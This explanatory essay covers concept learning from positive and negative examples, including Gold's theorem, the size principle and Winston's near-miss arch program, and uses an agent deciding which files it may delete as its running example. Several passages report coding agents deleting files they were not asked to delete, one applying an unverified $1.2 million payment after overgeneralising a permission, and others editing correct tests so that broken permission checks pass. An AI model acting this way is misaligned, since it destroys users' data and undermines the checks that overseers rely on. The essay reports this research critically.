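# Near misses and negative examples: how they show where an intended concept ends

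## What examples say about where a concept ends

Concept learning means working out a general category from particular cases. People do this with categories such as "bird" and "car", and a program does it when it learns to sort cases into those that belong and those that do not. A learner who sees only cases that belong may know a good deal about what the category contains but not where it ends. Cases from outside the category can help show where it ends, especially near misses, which fall outside in a single relevant respect.

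In the 1950s, psychologists studied how people perform the task, and in 1963 Hunt and Hovland made an early attempt to automate it. Mitchell (1979), in *An analysis of generalization as search problem*, treated it as a search in which the learner looks through candidate descriptions for one that covers the examples and excludes the non-examples. Most of the vocabulary below comes from Mitchell's later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997).

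### A rule for deleting files

Suppose a user asks a software agent to clear out a disk. The user is happy for the agent to delete a file only if it is old and backed up, but never states this rule, so the agent must infer it from which deletions the user allows and forbids. Users rarely list what is off-limits when they delegate. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removing the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical prompts raised the rate at which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, deleted files nobody had asked them to delete in 8% to 24% of file-management tasks, depending on the underlying model.

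Each file is a case, which the agent describes by its attributes. For simplicity, every file has five attributes with two values each: age (old or new), backup (present or absent), owner (the user or a colleague), location (a temporary folder or a project folder) and type (log or document). That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of file. Two files with the same five values count as the same case because the agent describes them identically.

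A concept is a set of cases, here the set of files that the agent may delete. A rule that sorts cases into allowed and forbidden defines such a set. A hypothesis is one candidate rule that the learner considers, and the hypothesis space is the set of all the candidates. An example is a case labelled as inside or outside the concept. If the user tells the agent that it may delete a file, that file is a positive example; if the user says the file is off-limits, it is a negative example. The labels indicate only whether a file belongs to the concept, so they would swap if the concept were "files the agent must leave alone".

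Even an agent that knows where the boundary is can delete the wrong file. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer who had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point somewhere else on the disk. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files. If the account is accurate, the agent had been told what not to touch but was wrong about where the files were. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes what seems to have been a simple mistake. A law professor wanted page numbers updated in some old lecture notes and lost a year of notes and his current syllabus, which he recovered through Dropbox. Do and colleagues attribute the violations in their own tests to agents misusing their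 tools rather than lacking knowledge, so better examples would presumably not prevent all of those 8% to 24%.

### More general and more specific rules

One rule is more general than another, and the second more specific, if the first allows everything the second allows and more. For example, the rule "old" is more general than "old and backed up" because it also allows old files that have no backup.

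Mitchell's chapter defines when one hypothesis is at least as general as another. Let h(x) = 1 mean that hypothesis h classifies case x as belonging to the concept. Then h₁ is at least as general as h₂ if, for every x, h₂(x) = 1 implies h₁(x) = 1. *Version Space Learning* (Williams, 2007) gives the same definition in terms of sets, where the more specific concept is a subset of the more general one.

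Some pairs of rules have no order between them because neither contains the other. "Old" allows an old file without a backup, which "backed up" forbids, and "backed up" allows a new file with a backup, which "old" forbids. The two ends of the ordering are a rule that allows anything and a rule that allows nothing. In *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the task is to predict which articles a user reads, and the two extremes are a user who reads everything and one who reads nothing.

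Generality has nothing to do with being right. It depends only on which cases two rules allow, whatever the user happens to want.

### Counting the rules

Now suppose the agent considers every rule that, for each attribute, requires one value, requires the other, or ignores the attribute. Five attributes give 3⁵ = 243 such rules. With a question mark for an ignored attribute, the user's rule is (old, backed up, ?, ?, ?) and "anything" is (?, ?, ?, ?, ?). Each required value halves the number of kinds of file a rule allows, so the user's rule allows 8 of the 32 kinds. All 243 rules allow at least one kind of file, so a rule that allows nothing has to be added separately, which brings the total to 244.

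Mitchell's own example works the same way. A learner tries to predict which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Each day has six attributes, five with two values and one with three, so there are 96 possible days and 1 + 4 · 3⁵ = 973 possible rules.

A hypothesis space of 244 rules is tiny. The 32 kinds of file have 2³² subsets, or about 4.3 billion, and in principle any of them could be the set that the agent may delete. But an agent that considered all of them could never infer anything about a kind of file it had not already seen. For every set that fits the examples and contains some unseen kind, an otherwise identical set without that kind fits them equally well. So exactly half of the remaining sets allow the agent to delete that kind and half forbid it, however many examples of other kinds the agent has seen. Mitchell's chapter concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions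 about the concept "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

The restriction can leave the agent unable to represent the user's rule. Suppose the user would accept any file that is old *or* backed up, which none of the 244 rules expresses. The user allows an old file without a backup, then a new file with one, the two alike in every other attribute. Any rule that allows both must ignore age and backup, so it also allows a new file without a backup that is otherwise the same. Once the user forbids that file, the agent has no rule left. A wrong verdict is also a problem, because a learner that eliminates every rule in conflict with an example will eliminate the correct one. The file example therefore assumes that the user's rule is among the 244 and that the user's verdicts are correct, neither of which is guaranteed with real users.

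### Why permitted deletions leave four rules standing

The user first lets the agent delete an old log file that has a backup, belongs to the user and sits in a temporary folder. This eliminates every rule that doesn't allow deleting the file. For each of the five attributes, a remaining rule must either require the value this file has or ignore the attribute, so 2⁵ = 32 of the 244 rules remain. (There also happen to be 32 kinds of file, since each attribute has two possible values.) The remaining rules range from one that allows deleting only files exactly like this one to one that allows deleting any file.

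Next the user lets the agent delete a colleague's document from a project folder. It too is old and backed up. This eliminates every rule that requires the file to be the user's own, to be in a temporary folder or to be a log. Poole and Mackworth's example of a newspaper reader uses the same step. The user reads one article about music and one that isn't, so if the rule is a simple list of requirements, music cannot be one of them. In the file example, one permitted deletion that changes owner, location and type eliminates as many rules as three deletions that change one each. Only age and backup remain in doubt. A rule can require the file to be old or ignore its age, and it can require a backup or ignore backups, which leaves 2² = 4 rules.

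The four agree about some files and disagree about others. Each column below stands for eight kinds of file.

| Rule | Old, backup | Old, no backup | New, backup | New, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "old and backed up" | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| "old" | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
| "backed up" | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |
| "anything" | allows | allows | allows | allows |

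The user will only ever permit deleting files from the first column, and all four rules allow every file in that column, so watching more permitted deletions won't rule out any of the four. The rules would still give conflicting answers for 24 of the 32 kinds of file. Mitchell's chapter describes voting as one way to use a partly learned concept. If the agent treated the four rules as equally likely and took a vote, it would estimate a one-half chance that it is allowed to delete an old file without a backup. For a new file without a backup, the chance would be one quarter, which is high when the file has no other copy.

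The same thing happens in a smaller example in Williams's slides, where each case is a shape of some size. After two positive examples, a large triangle and a large circle, two rules remain, "large" and "anything". A small circle, given as a negative example, then removes "anything". A rule that allows everything fits every possible positive example, so a learner that only removes rules that conflict with its examples can never remove it using positive examples alone.

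The learner may still have some other reason to prefer a narrow rule. A learner that always chose the narrowest rule consistent with the examples would settle on "old and backed up" here, and would be right. But it would have brought that preference to the task, since the permitted deletions fit "anything" equally well.

### Three questions about a forbidden file

Suppose the user now stops the agent from deleting a file. People use a negative example like this to answer three questions, which are easy to confuse.

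When a user forbids a file, that file is outside the concept, so every rule that allows it is wrong, including the rule that allows every file. How many other rules the example eliminates depends on which file the user happened to forbid.

A negative example may reveal little about why it falls outside the concept. In the example of Aldo's water sport, the learner has seen two good days, both sunny and warm with an unchanged forecast. Then comes a bad day, which is rainy and cold with a changed forecast but matches at least one of the good days in wind, humidity and water temperature. Three broadest rules fit everything the learner has seen: Aldo enjoys sunny days, or warm days, or days when the forecast stays the same. The bad day supports all three equally. Similarly, a user who forbids the deletion of a new file without a backup may object because the file is new, because it has no backup,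 or both, and the agent sees the same refusal in every case. Even if the user added that the missing backup was the problem, the agent would not know why it mattered. A user who fears losing the only copy might also object to deleting a file whose backup is corrupt, and none of the five attributes records whether a backup is corrupt.

A rule about which files an agent may delete does not determine what it should do instead of deleting a file, even if the agent has learned the rule perfectly. It could leave the file where it is, make a backup first, move the file to an archive or ask the user. Qu and colleagues describe a request to tidy a directory containing two trash files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production credentials. They say a cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all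 five files. If the user had forbidden it to delete the credentials file, the agent would have known to spare that file, but it would still have had to decide whether to ask about the two project files.

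## Learning from positive examples alone

The two permitted deletions left the agent with four rules, and no further permission could eliminate any of them. Perhaps the agent could instead guess a rule and revise the guess as more permissions come in. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what any method of this kind can learn.

### Gold's theorem

Gold wrote about languages, but for this purpose a language is just a set of sentences, so it is a concept, and each grammatical sentence is a positive example. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language, in any order and possibly with repeats, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies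 the language if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, though it needn't know that it has reached that point. To identify a whole class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class and for every allowed sequence.

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language from positive examples alone.

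A smaller class of rules shows why. Suppose the user's rule depends only on file size, in whole megabytes, and files can be arbitrarily large. The rule is either "up to n megabytes", for some number n, or "any size". Now suppose the user wants to defeat the agent and never forbids anything.

The user first permits only 1 MB files. This is a fair sequence for the rule "up to 1 MB", so an agent that can identify the class must eventually guess that rule. Once it does, the user permits a 2 MB file, then permits only 1 MB and 2 MB files until the agent guesses "up to 2 MB". The user then does the same with 3 MB, and so on.

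If at some stage, say 7 MB, the agent never makes the guess the user is waiting for, the user goes on permitting files of 1 to 7 MB forever. That sequence is fair for "up to 7 MB", so the agent has failed to identify that rule. If instead the agent makes the expected guess at every stage, the user eventually permits files of every size, and the sequence is fair for "any size". But the agent has changed its guess at every stage and never settles. Either way, the class contains a rule the agent cannot identify.

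The agent's method determines what it will guess after any given run of files, so the awkward sequence exists even if the user can't predict those guesses and nobody sets out to produce it. Gold's class fails for the same reason. If you list the sentences of the infinite language, the first n form a finite language for every n, and these finite languages correspond to the size limits.

Without the rule "any size", the agent could guess the largest size permitted so far, and it would be right as soon as the user permitted a file at the limit. Negative examples would also solve the problem. If the user eventually gave a verdict on every size, the agent could guess "any size" until the first refusal and the largest permitted size after that. Gold used the term "informant" for a source that eventually labels every sentence as in or out of the language. A learner with an informant can identify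 the context-sensitive languages, a very rich class, but from positive examples alone it can't even identify the regular languages, the ones that simple search patterns describe.

### Angluin's tell-tales

Some classes are learnable from positive examples, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which. Each language L in the class must have a finite "tell-tale", a set of sentences from L such that no language in the class both contains the whole set and is narrower than L. (Angluin also required a mechanical procedure for listing the tell-tales.)

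Once a learner has seen the tell-tale, guessing L is safe. If the guess is wrong, the true language isn't narrower than L, so it must contain some sentence that L lacks. The learner will eventually see that sentence and discover the mistake.

In the size example, a single 7 MB file is a tell-tale for "up to 7 MB", because every rule in the class that allows it also allows everything smaller. "Any size" has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of files has a largest member. If that file is 400 MB, the narrower rule "up to 400 MB" also allows the whole collection.

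Finite classes always meet the condition, so the agent's 244 rules do too. The two files the user has already permitted are a tell-tale for "old and backed up", because any of the 244 rules that allows both also allows all eight kinds of old, backed-up file.

Angluin's pattern languages are an infinite class that also meets this condition. A pattern mixes fixed characters with variables, as in "report-x-x", and its language contains every string produced by replacing each variable with non-empty text, such as "report-3-3" or "report-may-may". There are infinitely many patterns, but no pattern is longer than the strings it produces. A single example therefore fits only finitely many patterns, apart from differences in variable names, so the learner again has a finite list to choose from.

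### Guesses that are too broad

Angluin's condition guarantees only that some learner will succeed, so a careless one can still fail, even with just two rules to choose from. Suppose the agent guesses "old" when the user's rule is "old and backed up". Every file the user permits will be old, so every permission will seem to confirm the guess. If the agent had guessed "old, backed up and a log", the first permitted file that wasn't a log would have corrected it.

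If the correct language is a subset of the one a learner has guessed, positive examples can't reveal the mistake, because they all fit the guess. Linguists call this the subset problem. It also limits teachers: *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner taught only with positive examples must prefer the narrower of any two nested concepts.

### Do children get negative examples?

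Children seem to face the subset problem when they learn to talk. Johnson's example is a child who picks up all of English plus sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing the child hears would show that the extra sentences are wrong, yet children don't end up speaking this larger language.

The linguist C. L. Baker pointed out in 1979 that the problem is worst where a language has arbitrary exceptions. English speakers say "It is likely that Pat will complain" and "It is probable that Pat will complain". They also say "Pat is likely to complain", but not "Pat is probable to complain". Children generalise from what they hear, so we would expect them to extend the pattern from "likely" to "probable". If nobody corrects them, it is hard to explain how they learn not to. This is known as Baker's paradox.

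The claim that nobody corrects children's grammar draws heavily on Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon's 1970 study of when parents expressed approval. Parents responded mostly to whether a remark was true. A mother approved "Her curl my hair" because she was curling the child's hair, while "There's the animal farmhouse" met with disapproval because the building was a lighthouse. Explicit correction may not help much. In one often-quoted exchange, a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother supplies "Nobody likes me". After eight rounds, the child says "Nobody don't likes me".

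Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued in 2003 that adults correct children in a less obvious way, by restating the child's meaning in the correct form. In recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French, adults often responded to mistakes this way, and they did so more often than they repeated correct sentences. Since the child's version and the adult's mean the same thing, the difference between them points to the error. This is good evidence that negative examples are available to children. It is harder to show that children depend on them, since a child could take the adult's version as just another way of saying the same thing.

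Gold's theorem was first used in this debate to argue that children are born knowing something about grammar. If a child could consider any language, the possibilities would include a class like Gold's, which no learner can identify from positive examples. But children do learn to talk, so something must restrict the languages they consider, and that restriction is presumably innate.

According to Johnson, many who discussed this argument misunderstood Gold's theorem. The theorem concerns how the languages in a class relate to one another, whereas Terrence Deacon thought the difficulty came from the complexity of grammar. Any single language, however complicated, is trivial to identify, because a learner that always guesses it will be right. Jesse Prinz suggested that children could predict what adults will say and treat failed predictions as negative evidence. Johnson accepts that this could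 solve the subset problem, but not that it escapes the theorem, which applies to every possible learner, including the one Prinz describes.

Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's learner must succeed on every sequence of sentences, however odd, but has no time limit. A child has to succeed only on fairly normal speech, but must do so within a few years, after about 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. With a fixed deadline, Gold's learner would fail even on a class of two overlapping languages, because all the sentences before the deadline could belong to both. A class can therefore be learnable in one sense and not in the other, so children's success in learning their languages doesn't show that those languages meet Gold's standard.

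That seems to me a decisive objection to the argument from Gold's theorem. It weakens the subset problem much less, because that problem doesn't depend on perverse sequences. Even in ordinary speech, a child whose guess is too broad will hear nothing that contradicts it, unless the child notices what people *aren't* saying.

### Guessing the narrowest rule

The simplest solution is to guess the narrowest rule that fits the examples, a policy linguists call the subset principle. In the file example, the agent would settle on "old and backed up" after the second permission. If the user's rule is among the 244 and every permission is correct, its guess never permits a deletion the user would forbid.

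A single mistaken permission permanently broadens the rule, though. If the user absent-mindedly approves a new file that has a backup, the narrowest remaining rule is "backed up" or something broader, and no later permission can narrow it. The policy also needs a restricted hypothesis space, because if any set of files could be a rule, the narrowest one would contain only the kinds already permitted.

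An agent that only needs to find a file that is safe to delete may not need to identify the rule, since all four remaining rules allow deleting old, backed-up files. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a much more general result of this kind in 2024. For any countable list of infinite languages, there is a method that, given only positive examples, eventually produces only new sentences from the correct language.

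Recognising sentences that *don't* belong is harder. In 2025 Amin Karbasi and colleagues used the same framework to model hallucination detection, the task of telling a language model's false statements from its true ones. They showed that a detector trained only on correct statements faces the same obstacle as Gold's learner, and so fails for most collections of languages. Adding labelled examples of incorrect statements makes detection possible for every countable collection. These results concern what is possible in the limit and give no estimate of how many labelled errors a real detector would need.

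### The size principle

Another solution is to consider how the examples were chosen. Suppose the user picks five files to show the agent what it may delete, and all five are old and backed up. If the user would let the agent delete any file, this would be an unlikely coincidence, since only a quarter of the 32 kinds of file are both old and backed up.

The inference assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples came from inside the concept, in this case at random. If a rule allows K kinds of file, the chance of drawing any particular kind is 1/K, and the chance of a particular series of m draws is 1/Kᵐ. Narrower rules therefore give the same examples a higher probability, and their advantage grows with every example. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle.

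"Old and backed up" allows 8 kinds of file, "old" and "backed up" allow 16 each, and "anything" allows 32. After m permitted files, the probabilities that the four rules give to the examples are in the ratio

1 : 2⁻ᵐ : 2⁻ᵐ : 4⁻ᵐ

These add up to (1 + 2⁻ᵐ)². If the agent initially considered the rules equally likely, the probability that "old and backed up" is correct is 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵐ)². The formula applies from m = 2 onward, once only these four rules remain.

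Under weak sampling, by contrast, files come up regardless of the rule, and the user then labels them. Another permission therefore leaves each of the four rules with a probability of one quarter.

| Permitted files so far | "Old and backed up" is the rule | An old file without a backup is allowed | A new file without a backup is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, strong sampling | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
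| 5, strong sampling | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 10, strong sampling | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Any number from 2, weak sampling | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same five permissions can leave the agent almost certain or no more certain than before, depending on where they came from. Strong sampling is a reasonable assumption if the user went looking for typical files to delete, but not if the agent was working through an archive folder and asking about each file in turn. Every file in the folder may be old and backed up because of how the archive works, regardless of what the user would allow. Five files approved in a single click probably shouldn't count as five independent draws either.

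The size principle does not refute Gold's theorem either. A learner that assumes random sampling can still fail against a user like the one who held back large files until the agent had guessed wrongly, because that user was not sampling at random. With this assumption, the learner gives up on such sequences of examples but has a good chance of being right on more typical ones.

### Three Dalmatians

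Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. They showed 22 adults photographs of objects with made-up names such as "fep" and asked them to pick out the other feps from a set of 24 objects. People saw either one example, such as a Dalmatian, or three, which might all be Dalmatians, different kinds of dog, or different kinds of animal. Other trials used vegetables and vehicles.

After one example, people chose 96% of the objects that matched it most closely (the other Dalmatians), 76% of those at the next level up (other dogs) and 9% of those at the broadest level (other animals). After three examples of the narrowest kind, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. The second and third Dalmatians are consistent with "fep" meaning "dog", so a learner that only eliminated hypotheses would have had no reason to change its answers, but people went from accepting most of the other dogs to rejecting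 most of them.

More examples could also make people generalize more broadly. Seeing three different dogs raised their acceptance of other dogs to 91%, but they accepted only 4% of the other animals. After seeing three different animals, they accepted 87% of the remaining animals. In each case they chose roughly the narrowest natural category that covered the examples, as the size principle predicts if people start with a sensible set of categories.

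The experiment supports the principle, but under conditions that suit it, because an experimenter who presents three feps has clearly chosen them to show what the word means. The model has been less successful with young children. Later experiments found a U-shaped pattern over development that the model couldn't reproduce, even with similarity judgements that reflected the children's own.

### When permission spreads

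Language-model agents can draw much broader conclusions from a few permissions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry notes from one session to the next. An agent first worked on one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases along the lines of "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user.

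The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a new session with a much more serious task. A model acting as judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at 9. In 200 of the 300 later tasks, the agent should have checked with the user before acting. In the other 100, it should have run an optional test that would have revealed a problem.

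In one case, a user told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking. The model wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, it had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

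The table gives the share of runs in which five Claude models acted without asking on the 100 everyday-life tasks that called for confirmation. In the "transcript" condition, the model saw the original conversation instead of its own note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
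| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

This can be read as a case of learning from positive examples alone, although Liang and colleagues don't present it that way. Each permission is a positive example of a task the agent may do without confirmation. It fits both "minor chores" and "everything", and the user never gives an example of a task on which the agent must still ask. The reading is imperfect because "You don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a general request rather than just an example, although few people would take it to cover a $1.2 million payment. The researchers had also instructed the agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

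Some of the broadening happened when the models wrote their notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because transcripts also raised the rate of unsafe actions. Even notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

In another of their experiments, the positive examples were up to fifteen sessions of repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. The agents then encountered 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code, a safeguard such as a permission check, was broken. In 11% of runs without memory, Sonnet 4.6 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. This rose to 52% after one repair session and 99% after fifteen.

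A learner following the size principle should have altered fewer tests as it saw more repairs, because each repair that involved an outdated test should have made it more confident that the lesson applied only to outdated tests. Not every model showed a steady rise (Opus 4.8 went from 7% after one session to 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen), and each figure is based on only six sequences of sessions. Still, none of the five models altered fewer tests after fifteen sessions than after one.

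Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside the original permission, so their rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They suggest training models to record which task and occasion a permission was for, and who gave it. The software around an agent could also ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, and models could learn to treat such preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. They have not tested any of these measures. Because narrow-looking notes still caused harm, they recommend judging any fix by the agent's actions as well as its notes.

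## Winston's near misses

None of the agents in those experiments had seen a task on which it was supposed to stop and ask. A teacher can deliberately supply cases of that kind. Patrick Winston, then a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky at MIT, wrote an early program that learned from them. He described it in his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and a version appeared in 1975 as a chapter of *The Psychology of Computer Vision*. In the usual illustration, the program learns what an arch made of three toy blocks is. The teacher shows it some structures that are arches and others that narrowly fail to be.

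### Describing a scene

The program turns each scene into a network and compares the networks instead of the pictures. Points in a network stand for objects, and labelled arrows stand for relations such as "supports" or "touches". Minsky and Papert (1971) point out in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that two drawings can look quite different and still have the same network, because the network records only how the blocks are related to one another.

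Bundy's later reconstruction of the program, in *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (1981), gives an idea of what such a description contains. It lists the facts about one arch with blocks a, b and c. Blocks a and b are standing and c is lying down. Block a is to the left of b, and both support and touch c.

The description of the first arch becomes the program's model. It contains everything the program recorded about that arch, with no indication of which facts matter. When given a second scene, the program matches its blocks with those in the model, then records where the two descriptions in each pair agree and differ. The teacher's verdict determines what the program does with the differences.

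### The arch lesson

Winston went through the lesson in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course he taught in 2010. The lintel is the block on top, and the pillars are the two blocks under it.

| Scene | Arch? | Difference from the model | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White brick resting on two pillars | Yes | None (first example) | This becomes the model |
| Lintel no longer on the pillars | No | Support is missing | Pillars must support the lintel |
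| Pillars pushed together | No | Pillars touch | Pillars must not touch |
| Red lintel | Yes | Red, where the model has white | Lintel may be white or red |
| Blue lintel | Yes | Blue, where the model has white or red | Lintel may be any colour |
| Wedge-shaped lintel | Yes | Wedge, where the model has a brick | Lintel may be any toy block |

In the first negative example, the network is missing two "supports" arrows, one for each pillar. Winston counts this as one difference that appears twice. Since nothing else has changed, the missing support must be why the structure isn't an arch, so the program changes "supports" to "must support". In the second negative example, the pillars touch, a relation the model lacks, so the program adds "must not touch".

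Minsky and Papert show the two negative examples in the opposite order, and the program learns the same two conditions. In their account, before the program is told whether the structure with the touching pillars is an arch, it compares the structure to everything in its memory, including tables and towers. The arch is the closest match, so the program tentatively calls the structure an arch. The negative example therefore corrects a mistake the program was about to make.

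The program compares the model with a negative example. If only the model has a certain relation, the program requires that relation, which excludes scenes that lack it. If only the negative example has the relation, the program forbids it, which excludes scenes that have it.

For a feature with two values, requiring one is the same as forbidding the other. In the file example, "must have a backup" and "must not lack a backup" are the same rule. With three or more values, requiring one is stricter than forbidding another. Suppose the teacher had rejected the arch with the red lintel, and its only difference was that the lintel was red instead of white. The program could conclude that lintels must be white, or only that they must not be red. The second rule allows a blue lintel and the first does not. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, notes that there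 can be several ways to tighten a single relation. So even a negative example with one difference can leave open how far the learner should narrow its rule.

Positive examples can only loosen the model, by an amount that depends on the categories the program already has. The most cautious response to the wedge would be to invent a category containing only bricks and wedges. According to Minsky and Papert, the program instead used the smallest existing category containing both, "prism". If the teacher then showed it an arch with a pyramid on top, the program would move up to "object", which covers every block. After either change, the program accepts shapes it has never seen on an arch, and only another negative example could reverse that.

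### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect, while a far miss differs in several. Both negative examples in the arch lesson are near misses. A structure whose pillars touch and whose lintel is on the floor would be a far miss.

A change in one respect has to count as one difference, even if it alters several recorded facts. When pillars a and b are pushed together, for example, a program may record that a touches b, that b touches a, and that each is next to the other. The count also depends on the learner's vocabulary. Minsky and Papert describe a structure of nine blocks that the program could represent only as a complicated set of relations until it learned "arch", which made the description much simpler. A change to one of the arches might then count as one difference instead of many.

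Writers disagree about what a near miss should be close to. Porter measures the difference from the learner's current description of the concept. McLure, Friedman and Forbus, in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, describe Winston's near miss as differing in only one way from the intended concept.

The file example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the user permits the colleague's document, then forbids another of the colleague's documents, which is in the same project folder and is old but has no backup. This file fails only one of the user's two requirements, so it is near to the intended concept whenever it appears. If it came straight after the first permission, for the user's own temporary log, it would be a far miss for the agent, which would see four differences (backup, owner, location and type) and couldn't tell which one mattered.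 After the second permission, the agent knows that owner, location and type are irrelevant, so the file is a near miss that differs only in its lack of a backup.

A teacher who wants to predict the effect of an example needs Porter's version, because what the agent can learn from the file depends on its current model. Nearness to the intended concept still matters, because no amount of preparation would make a new file without a backup equally useful. An agent that knows neither of the two requirements can't tell why that file was refused, and an agent that knows one of them would reject the file anyway.

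*Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018) also measures nearness from the learner's model but allows a few changes instead of one. Barnwell's program, STUDENT, learns concepts that occur in stories. A teacher introduces "revenge" with the sentence "Mary's harming Sue leads to Sue's harming Mary", and two more positive examples show that other people can take either part. STUDENT then accepts a version in which Sue harms Mary *accidentally*. The teacher rejects it, and STUDENT stops accepting accidental harm from anyone. STUDENT doesn't learn from an example that is too many changes away from its current model.

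A harder problem arises when the learner's description leaves out the feature that matters. Suppose the agent doesn't record whether a file has a backup. A permitted file and a forbidden one that differ only in whether they have backups will look identical to it, so the opposite verdicts will seem contradictory. Bundy warns that the reconstructed program will report contradictory evidence, try to remake an earlier choice "and then collapse in a heap".

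That failure is visible, but a far miss can also pass for a near miss without the agent noticing. For example, a user might forbid a file only because it has no backup. If the file is also new, and the agent sees only that it is new, the agent will wrongly conclude that files must be old.

The arch program had a similar gap. Minsky and Papert acknowledge that the concept it learned does not include a passage through the structure, which is arguably what makes something an arch. The rule requires that the two pillars not touch, but not that the space between them be clear. Freiling, in *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, proposed extending the program to represent the functional properties of objects.

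### Why the program needed a careful teacher

A positive example can differ from the model in any number of ways, because the program can safely loosen every relation that differs. If a negative example differs in several ways, any one of those differences might be the reason it is negative. Porter writes that this is why Winston permitted only near misses as negative examples.

When more than one difference remained, the program ranked them by importance and acted on the top one. For toy blocks, Minsky and Papert say, support and contact should take priority over colour, shape and relations such as "in front of". They add that a different subject might need different priorities, and that with the wrong ones learning could be "slow or simply wrong". If a later example contradicted the choice, the program went back and tried another difference.

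The order of the examples matters. Suppose the program has seen only brick lintels when the teacher rejects a structure with a wedge on top and touching pillars. The structure differs from the earlier arches in two ways, and the program might wrongly conclude that wedges are forbidden. If it had already seen a proper arch with a wedge on top, the touching pillars would be the only difference. Minsky and Papert say that examples in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track", and it might have to back up or restart.

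Far misses also interfere with an earlier step, the pairing of blocks in the scene with blocks in the model. Finding the best match between two large networks can take impractically long, and there may be several good matches. Porter says that Winston ignored the problem of multiple matches by expecting the teacher to keep the differences small. Bundy's version tries every pairing and picks the one with the lowest penalty for mismatches, which assumes that even a negative example will be almost a positive one. That assumption fails if a structure has very little in common with an arch, and the program may then pair a pillar with a lintel before it starts to identify which difference makes the example negative.

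The teacher therefore had to know roughly what model of the concept the program had built so far. Winston treated this as a general condition of teaching, part of what he called a covenant between teacher and student. Winston (1978) placed learning from a teacher's samples on a scale that runs from being programmed, through being told, to discovering things unaided.

Minsky and Papert imagine a child who learns without a teacher, by trying to drive a toy car through the blocks. The first arch is an interesting obstacle, pillars that touch make the game impossible, and a lintel that isn't resting on the pillars makes it too easy. The child can therefore sort the structures by how well the game works, and the results match what the teacher told the program. But the child must think of plausible structures and work out roughly why one has failed, and Minsky and Papert doubt that four attempts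 would be enough.

A program that sees all its examples at once has less need for them to be in a particular order. INDUCE, by Ryszard Michalski and colleagues, starts with a description of one positive example and searches for variations that cover more positive examples and fewer negative ones. Winston thought this approach suited computers, which have plenty of memory, and that his own was closer to how people learn. He also said that Michalski's program had produced better descriptions of soybean diseases than those in the plant pathology books.

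### Two bounds instead of one model

Much of the trouble with the order of examples comes from keeping only one model of the concept. *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* (Young, Plotkin and Linz, 1977) proposed keeping two descriptions. One is a lower bound, which covers the cases the learner has already inferred to be examples of the concept. The other is an upper bound, which limits how general the concept can be. Positive examples affect only the lower bound, and negative examples affect only the upper one.

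Bundy's program does this separately for each feature. For example, a pillar and the lintel can be separate or touching, and if they touch, they can either "marry" or "abut". Suppose the lower bound is "marry", because that is how the blocks touched in the first arch, and the upper bound still allows any relation. A new structure in which they abut falls between the bounds, so the program can't classify it. If the teacher says it is an arch, the lower bound rises to "touching". Otherwise the upper bound drops to "marry" and the two bounds meet, so the program has determined that the pillar and lintel of an arch must marry.

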